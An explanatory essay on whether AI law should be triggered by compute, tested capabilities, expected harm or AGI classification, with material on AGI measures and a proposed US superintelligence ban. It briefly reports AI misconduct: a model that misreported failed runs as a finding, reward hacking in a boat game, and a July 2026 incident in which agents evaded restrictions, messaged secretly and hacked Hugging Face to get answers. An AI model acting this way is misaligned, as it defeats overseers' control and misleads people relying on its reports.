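# Whether AI regulation should be keyed to capabilities, outcomes, or classification as general intelligence

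## What is a regulatory trigger, and which ones are proposed for advanced AI?

A regulatory trigger is the fact about a system, a developer or an event that makes a legal control apply. For example, driving above the speed limit triggers a fine, and reaching $250 billion in assets triggers stricter supervision of an American bank by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, lists the bank rule among its precedents for AI.

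Governments that want to control advanced AI must choose which fact triggers regulation. Some people want the law to depend on what a system can do, some on whether it counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and some on how much harm it is likely to do to humanity. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though the exact definition is disputed. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans across most such tasks, though some bills define it more broadly. As of December 2026, bills before lawmakers in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence, so the wording of a definition may soon determine what companies can lawfully build.

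### Purpose, trigger and duty

A regulatory trigger is the condition that determines whom a law applies to. Arguments about AI law often confuse the trigger with the law's purpose and its duties. The purpose is the result the law is meant to achieve, such as fewer deaths, and the duties are what the people covered must do or stop doing. For example, a legislature that wants to prevent human extinction could write a law whose trigger is a model's score on a biology test and whose duty is to send the government a form. It could also attach a total ban to the same score.

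A law's trigger can differ from the harm it aims to prevent. California's SB 53 (2025) targets catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the California Department of Technology's page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these are companies that train a model with more than a set amount of computing and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Computing and revenue are only indirect measures of catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require another law.

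How precise a trigger needs to be depends on the duty attached to it. A crude trigger can be good enough for a reporting duty, where a mistake means a company spends an afternoon on a needless form, but far too crude for a prohibition, where a mistake takes a harmless product away from the company and its customers.

### Three imagined statutes and one system

Suppose that a legislature wants to prevent a catastrophe and has settled on a ban as the duty. It could write any of these sentences:

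- Capability: "No one may operate an AI system that, in a test approved by the regulator, guides a novice through making a virus able to start a pandemic."
- Classification: "No one may operate an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks."
- Expected harm: "No one may operate an AI system if the chance that it will kill a million people within a year exceeds one in a million."

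A capability threshold, as in the capability sentence, is a level of tested ability at which a control applies. A risk threshold, as in the expected-harm sentence, is the maximum tolerated probability of a harm of a given size.

Now suppose a drug company has trained a model to design viruses that carry healthy genes into patients' cells. The model plans laboratory work better than most virologists, and in the regulator's test it enables a novice to make a dangerous virus. It cannot keep accounts, argue over a contract or follow the plot of a novel. It runs on one computer with no internet connection, and only eleven vetted employees have access. The capability rule bans the model, but the AGI rule does not, because the model fails at most of the mental work people do. Under the expected-harm rule, somebody has to estimate how likely those employees are to misuse the model or let it be stolen.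 With such tight security, the expected harm could well fall below the limit, and the company would then be allowed to keep using the model.

If the company puts the model online for anyone to download, the expected-harm rule probably bans it too, because expected harm depends on who has a system and what surrounds it. The results under the other two rules don't change. If the company instead restricts access to the model but trains it until it matches people across most cognitive work, the AGI rule starts to apply, even though the virus is no easier to make.

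Most AI-specific triggers so far are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, rather than directly on any of these facts. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and an order that President Biden issued in 2023 set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would have to run nonstop for nearly four months to reach the higher figure. Training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what its drafters care about.

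The main attraction of compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. This matters because some controls, such as licenses and bans, act before a harm occurs (*ex ante*), while others, such as lawsuits for damages, act afterwards (*ex post*). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the term "determination time" for the moment at which anyone can first measure a quantity. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can observe its effects on society only after release. Those measurements come too late to trigger duties that apply earlier. For example, a rule about choosing training data is little use to a developer who learns after release that the rule applied. Any ban on *building* a system, as opposed to releasing it, has this problem, whether the statute names a dangerous ability or AGI, because nobody can test a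 system that does not exist yet. Such a ban therefore needs either a forecast or a proxy.

### Rules, standards and the speed limit

Lawyers call "Do not exceed 55 miles per hour" a rule because the legislature settles its content before anyone drives. "Drive safely" is a standard, because a court decides what it required after looking at what the driver did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule typically costs more to create, but a standard costs more to apply, because each person has to interpret it before acting and each court has to interpret it again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can learn at little cost what it requires.

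Drafting a rule is worth the effort when the same question comes up millions of times, as it does on roads. Few companies train the most advanced models, so judged by drafting effort alone, a standard looks better for them than it does for drivers. But much of a standard's content is decided after the event, which is too late if the event is the death of a large part of humanity.

The expected-harm sentence above works more like a standard than a rule, even though it contains a number, because somebody has to exercise judgment in each case to arrive at that number. Applying "most cognitive tasks" also takes judgment, unless the statute lists the tasks. The capability sentence comes closest to a rule like "55 miles per hour", if the regulator has published the test.

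A law can also mix the two forms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles for frontier developers and move toward specific rules over time, on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new. That advice concerns duties, and a company under close supervision can work under a vague duty for a while, but it needs to know whether the law applies to it at all. In the United States this is partly a constitutional matter. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues from that doctrine and its European counterpart that legal definitions must be precise.

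Rules fit some cases badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes them as generalizations that officials follow even where they give the wrong answer. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases it should spare, as when a speed limit forbids a skilled driver from doing 60 on an empty road. It is under-inclusive when it spares cases it should catch, as when the same limit allows a driver to do 50 in thick fog. If officers ignored the limit whenever it seemed pointless, it would only be advice. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, a response to a draft of the California report, grant that setting a limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but point out that governments set limits anyway. An objection to a trigger therefore has to show that it misclassifies too many cases, or that the few it does misclassify are very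 bad.

Definitions of AI that compare machines with people have a poor record as a basis for regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) distinguishes definitions based on an analogy with human intelligence from those based on specific technical competence, and AGI and superintelligence are usually defined in the first way. Schuett tested existing definitions of plain "AI" and found them vague, partly because people disagree about what human intelligence is. They also covered game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some were too narrow as well, because they required a system to achieve its goals and so excluded a self-driving car that is dangerous because it cannot reliably recognize pedestrians. Schuett proposes naming the sources of the particular risk instead, whether they are technical methods, uses such as facial recognition, or capabilities. These problems don't prove that AGI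 is undefinable, but a trigger based on AGI would start from the same comparison with humans and would need a definition that avoids them.

### When a proxy stops working

A speed limit works because speed and danger stay linked from year to year, and because drivers cannot easily make a fast car register as a slow one. When either condition fails, a rule can stay in force without serving its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, calls this the governance misspecification problem. Its article of that name takes the idea from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to build into the training than winning. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

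Some triggers are badly drafted from the start. A 2011 Nevada statute on driverless cars defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Read literally, the statute covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

In other cases the proxy works at first, but advances in technology make it obsolete. In 1991, American export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000, officials had raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit was largely ineffective, yet controls of this form lasted until 2006. The Institute for Law & AI expects training compute thresholds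 to go out of date in the same way.

A proxy fails in the way that matters most for AI when people deliberately target it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits and sold the new versions there. A year later the department announced a ban on those as well. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, see it in AI testing, where developers now organize whole development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits. They argue that the usual response, replacing a failed test with a better one, treats each failure as a local technical fault when the fault lies in the wider system. Developers want high scores on a benchmark but low scores on a test that can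 trigger a ban, so a regulator cannot count on them to show what their models can do.

### Five tests for a trigger

Five questions bring these points to bear on any proposed trigger.

1. Can somebody check it before harm occurs? The fact has to be measurable early enough for the duty to matter, and preferably by someone other than the developer. The California report warns, from experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, that companies left to decide for themselves whether a law covers them may all conclude that it does not.

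2. Does it track danger? This test pulls against the first. Arnold and Bernardo accept that compute follows risk less closely than tested capabilities or risk itself, and they defend it all the same, because capabilities and risk are harder to measure and define.

3. Can a developer evade it? Redesigning a product to fall just under a line is one way, and training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is another. The second can leave a system with similar abilities and a much lower compute count.

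4. Does it spare useful systems? A legislature can soften an over-inclusive trigger without moving the line. It can exempt whole categories, put lighter duties on some developers, or release a model from control after months of use in which it has not contributed to the risk in question.

5. Who decides? Schauer treats rules largely as devices for allocating power. An officer enforcing a limit of 55 only reads a speed, whereas an officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" decides what is lawful. A capability trigger gives power to whoever writes the test, an AGI trigger to whoever interprets the definition, and an expected-harm trigger to whoever makes the estimate. Power over later changes matters as much, since Arnold and Bernardo expect any AI threshold to become obsolete by default. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered.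 Legislators struck that power out, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and now receive yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology instead. That guards against an official who stretches the law, at the cost of a new vote whenever the trigger needs to move. Arnold and Bernardo would rather let an agency make the changes and confine it with a clause stating the law's purpose.

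## Can a regulator tell whether a system is generally intelligent?

A law triggered by AGI gives power to whoever interprets the definition, and that person would have plenty of definitions to choose from. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four families:

- Essence-based definitions describe the system itself. "AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks" belongs here.
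- Development-based definitions describe the route by which engineers might build it. An example is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular brain in software.
- Definitions based on sociotechnical change describe what happens to society. "Transformative AI", for instance, usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Risk-based definitions name abilities that would make a system dangerous, such as the ability to plan against its operators and carry out the plan.

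A system can meet one kind of definition of general intelligence and fail the others. A program that could do any office job but ran only in a locked laboratory would meet a definition based on matching humans at most cognitive tasks, but not one based on transforming society.

People also use different kinds of definitions for AGI. OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (date from Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This definition depends on economically valuable work, so a system could be brilliant at chess, poetry and conversation without qualifying.

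The Institute's review concludes that definitions based on impacts or capabilities usually serve regulators better than other kinds. Policymakers seem to prefer other definitions, however. The review cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that definitions based on human-like performance were more common among policymakers, while AI researchers more often used definitions based on technical function.

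### Grading performance and breadth separately

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with a grid called "Levels of AGI". One axis is how well a system performs, and the other is whether it is narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the upper levels. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso. The AI systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI", a level below competent.

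Two features of the grid would help a regulator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the grid's designers cared about what a system can do, not how it does it, so nobody has to settle whether a machine really thinks. A system can also count as general without a body, although physical skills make it more general.

To apply the grid, an official would have to draw up a list of tasks and compare the system's performance on each with that of adults skilled at it. Suppose the list has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 90th percentile on 55 of them and the 20th on the other 45. If "most" means more than half, the system is an expert AGI. But if another official replaced ten of the tasks it does well with ten it does badly, the same system would be strong on only 45 and would not qualify even as competent, though both lists could look reasonable.

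Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of breadth instead. These levels would accommodate partly general systems, but someone still has to list the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that current measures miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match, partly because these gaps make it harder for policymakers to write effective rules.

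### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most major IQ tests. The theory draws on more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or memory, which divides into narrower ones.

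The measure covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. A tester gives the system tasks for each narrow ability within these, many of them adapted from tests for humans, and adds up the points. Some tasks are school questions, such as naming the shape of a molecule. Others are things most adults do without effort, such as remembering the name of somebody they met yesterday.

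| Ability | What the tasks test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
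| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 57 points on the measure, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the researchers behind the measure, argued that closing most of the remaining gap would take only ordinary research and engineering. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so its score is a poor guide to how close current systems are to general intelligence.

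One advantage of the measure as a legal trigger is that its outline comes from a theory that no AI company can rewrite. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory leaves testers to choose how to adapt human tasks to machines, how much each ability counts and how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe kinds of tasks rather than publishing a fixed set of questions, and let testers use the best material available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that a company and a regulator could test the same model in good faith and disagree about its score.

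A system's score also depends on how the test is set up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, when run with the benchmark's standard harness (the software and tools around the model). It scored 99.9% with a more elaborate harness (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). If a law set its threshold at 80%, whether it applied to the model would depend on which harness was used.

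The score also tracks danger poorly, which is a bigger problem for a safety law. Hearing counts for as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized professional know-how, so a model earns no points for being able to guide a novice through making a virus. The requirement of 100 points is also stricter than the ordinary idea of general intelligence, which a deaf professor would meet despite losing most of the points for auditory processing. A developer could therefore avoid the law by selling a model that cannot process sound and leaving customers to connect it to separate speech software.

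### How the formula decides the legal class

A system that scores 100% on eight of the ten abilities and 0% on the other two has an average score of 80%. Another common way to combine ten scores is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product. The system's geometric mean is 0% because two of its scores are zero. If a statute set its threshold at 75%, the system would be above it under the average but below it under the geometric mean.

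Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the plain average is the wrong choice because it allows a strength in one ability to make up for a complete absence of another. In people, abilities depend on each other. Somebody with very poor working memory will struggle to reason through a long problem, for example. Fourati uses a family of formulas in which a single number, *p*, sets how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. For ten scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>, the combined score is

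((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The generalized mean of the ten scores is the ordinary average when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and moves toward the lowest score as *p* falls further. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (a point more than in Hendrycks and colleagues' table), 16% on the geometric mean and 24% on Fourati's measure. Of these three measures, a 50% threshold would therefore cover GPT-5 only under the ordinary average.

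GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than 0% only because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The choice of number has a large effect on the score, even though no test could distinguish an ability level of a millionth of full marks from one of a hundredth. The imaginary system with two zeros scores 6% with the first number and 40% with the second.

Small improvements can also change a system's score substantially. In the table above, raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0 to 3 points would lift its average from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean, with no floor, would rise from 0% to 54%. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold by adding mediocre memory to an existing product.

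Fourati has a good case if the aim is to measure how much a machine resembles a balanced human mind. But a safety regulator needs to track danger. Being unable to hear does not make a model that is superb at virology any safer, yet formulas that penalize weaknesses lower its score. A regulator might therefore prefer a very high value of *p*, at which the result approaches the best of the ten scores, but the formula would then no longer measure generality.

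### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make legal rights depend on AGI, with a great deal of money at stake. For years, their partnership included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traces how the test for AGI changed.

When OpenAI and Microsoft began their partnership in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was the phrase in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence,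 but this test still required a forecast of what the systems could earn. Because it measured profitability rather than intelligence, it might also have counted a very profitable advertising tool as AGI while excluding a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

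This arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a license through 2032, but that the license would no longer be exclusive. Under the new agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI said the agreement offered greater predictability.

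The companies had strong reasons to find a workable test, but they settled on dates. They were renegotiating many other terms at the same time, so this doesn't prove that an expert panel could never have reached a verdict. They could use dates because they only had to divide up money and rights. A legislature that fears a dangerous system cannot substitute a date, because it does not know when the system will arrive.

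In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. If the committee defines AGI too broadly or too narrowly, its report will cover slightly too much or too little, which matters far less than the same mistake in a ban.

### Three verdicts in ten weeks

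OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) turned Brockman's position into a flat statement that Astra qualifies. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* reported that AI experts doubted the claim.

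If the law had regulated AGI, a regulator would have had to decide whether Brockman's statement was an admission, and Brockman, as the company's president, would have had good reason not to make it. Companies talk freely about AGI partly because using the word currently has few consequences.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on the kind of work done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they apply to human coworkers. GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average, tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so they stress that this score does not make the model two-thirds of an employee. In one experiment,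 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard, even though two of them topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. A regulator would have ranked those two above every other model on benchmarks but failed both on their finished work.

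Epoch's results are good evidence that these models don't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter, although the results come from one small organization whose work is unusual. They are weaker evidence about whether the models are AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, because many well-educated adults have never planned an AI experiment and would presumably fail Epoch's tasks too.

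Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, reached a third verdict in the same month in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The model wrote six working games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions, and drafted a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it. But its first version of a website about a poetry course was accurate and joyless, and it did not notice the problem until Mollick complained. By early November, informed people had answered "yes", "almost" and "not at this job" about the leading models, and each answer was defensible under the definition or standard used.

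OpenAI was far more definite about Astra's cybersecurity abilities than about whether it was AGI. It announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, which means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI restricted access to those abilities as a result, but it made no changes because of its remark about AGI.

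### Whether the label should matter

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reaching AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. They say a company's announcement that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, is "not an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or anyone working on safety. A general-purpose system changes the economy only as people develop the products, habits and institutions that put it to use, which takes time.

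The argument is convincing about economic effects, but a catastrophe may not require widespread adoption, since one malicious user with one copy of a model could be enough. Even then, as with the drug company's virus model, the danger would come from a particular ability rather than from generality.

Generality might matter more for the danger of a system escaping human control. To survive without its operators, a system might have to earn money, write software, deceive people and fix its own mistakes, and a narrow system that lacked any one of these skills might get stuck. This is the best reason to care about breadth, but it supports testing for that combination of skills, not for unrelated ones such as musical judgment.

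The law can also draw a line where there is no sudden change. People's judgment doesn't suddenly improve when they turn 18, but the law lets them vote from that day. Courts and expert panels also routinely apply vague categories. Juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and patent examiners decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person.

Courts even classify people by intellectual ability. The US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002. In 2014 it struck down a Florida rule that excluded further evidence of disability once a prisoner had scored above 70 on an IQ test. The Court held that because IQ tests have a margin of error, judges must also hear evidence of how a prisoner copes with daily life when the score falls within that margin of the cutoff. A court could likewise treat an AGI score as one piece of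 evidence among several.

This reply shows that vagueness alone does not rule out an AGI trigger. But AI tests differ from IQ tests in ways that weaken the comparison. Psychologists have given IQ tests to many thousands of people and know what a score of 70 implies about a person's life. There is no comparable population of AI systems, and a new harness can quickly change a model's score. A court in a capital case also rules on one person after a long hearing, whereas an AI regulator might have to rule before release on a model that millions of people are waiting to use, against a company with a strong interest in the result.

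If a statute used the term "AGI" without defining it, courts in many countries would give it its ordinary meaning, which the Institute for Law & AI's review warns may differ from what experts mean. That ordinary meaning is still changing, partly because of what company presidents tell reporters. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing their own definition, as bills to ban superintelligence have done. To apply a definition of AGI, a panel would need a list of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, a formula for combining the scores and a rule about which tools the system may use. The panel could then tell whether a system met the legal definition, but the law would depend on a set of test scores, many of them for abilities that have little to do with the harm it is meant to prevent.

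## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

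The open letter leaves others to decide who counts as a scientist when judging consensus, and whether public buy-in means a poll, a referendum or an ordinary legislative vote. Scientific consensus would also be hard to reach, because researchers would have to agree that a system is safe before anyone is allowed to build it. Theory and experiments on weaker systems could provide some evidence, but methods that control weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, which is one reason people fear superintelligence.

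The most detailed attempt to turn the idea into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. The bill contains neither of the statement's conditions. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so only a later act of Congress could lift it.

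### Four triggers in one bill

The bill combines nearly every kind of trigger under discussion. The table draws on Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine that quotes the bill at length.

| Clause | Systems it covers | Kind of trigger | Consequence |
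|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Those that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Classification | Permanent ban |
| Threat to humanity | Those able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Capability, named by the harm it could cause | Permanent ban |
| Precursor characteristics | Those that show any one of six listed traits | Capability | Ban |
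| Advanced AI | Those whose training took 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Training compute | Pause, then a federal charter |

Only an estimate of expected harm is missing, because the threat clause depends on whether a system *could* destroy humanity, not on how likely it is to do so.

According to Reason, the ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. Investors and hobbyists who had downloaded a model could therefore break the law, as could laboratories. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, gives the maximum penalty for individuals as 20 years in prison and compares it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

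Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. A developer who believed that a model fell short of superintelligence could still go to prison if there were obvious signs that it might be superintelligent.

### Match or exceed, most or many

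The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary and the bill introduced on September 23. The summary covered systems with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill covers systems that *beat* human performance in *most* domains or tasks.

Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks, and a model does better than people on 30, equally well on 25 and worse on 45. The September 3 wording would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people on 55 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The September 23 wording would not ban it, because it exceeds people on only 30. The model is even further from meeting the Statement on Superintelligence's description, which requires a system to be significantly better than *all* humans at *essentially all* tasks.

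OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day that Sanders and Casar published their summary, which makes it a convenient test case. The summary's wording almost certainly covers Astra, which writes software, solves unfamiliar puzzles and plans research at least as well as ordinary adults do. Those tasks alone probably make up a broad range. Whether the narrower wording covers it is more debatable, and depends mostly on what "human" means. If it means a typical adult, Astra probably exceeds human performance on most tasks that people can do at a computer. If it means people who do the work for a living, Epoch AI's results suggest that Astra falls short, since Epoch's staff would have rejected or sent back everything the model produced.

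The outcome of a case could also depend on the phrase "domains or tasks". Suppose the regulator's 100 tasks fall into ten domains, and 55 of them are programming tasks because programmers wrote the list. A model that beat humans at every programming task and nothing else would beat them at most tasks, but in only one of the ten domains. The "or" would let a prosecutor choose whichever count produced a violation.

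The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the required level. This prevents a company from avoiding the ban by selling a model without hearing and letting customers add speech software, which a rule based only on the model's test score would allow. But the phrase also makes a developer answerable for tools that others may invent later. A new harness can raise a model's scores sharply, as it did for Astra, so a modest model could become illegal without further training.

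### The ability to overthrow humanity

The threat clause doesn't require comparing a system with people or listing tasks. It could cover a narrow system and would exclude a broadly able but harmless one. It also reflects the sponsors' fears more closely than the comparison clause does. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Sanders asked whether people really want to develop something that "could act independently of human control".

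Nobody can test directly for the ability to disempower humanity, and no published test comes close to establishing it. A regulator could measure narrower abilities that contribute to it, such as breaking into computers, earning money or persuading people, and would then have to judge whether together they amount to that ability. OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, which is one of these narrower abilities.

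An incident from July 2026 shows another difficulty. The sponsors cite it in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release that accompanied their summary. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

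Breaking into one company is far less serious than disempowering humanity, but the agents worked as a group, and a group can do things that one member cannot. If one copy of a model is harmless but a million cooperating copies are dangerous, whether the model has "sufficient capabilities" depends on how many copies its owner can afford to run. A regulator would have to decide how many copies to assume, and the bill's sponsors would presumably want a high number.

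The summary's version of the clause has a much lower threshold, because it counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. People often undermine governments with leaks, forged documents and propaganda, and the leading models can help with all of these. Read that way, the clause would cover many systems that don't threaten anyone's survival.

### One trait out of six

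The precursor list would affect today's models most. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason. The first of the six is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

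The best evidence that these traits already exist comes from the bill's sponsors. Reason points out that when they introduced the bill, they announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If they are right, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with research and development. People could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but as Reason notes, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

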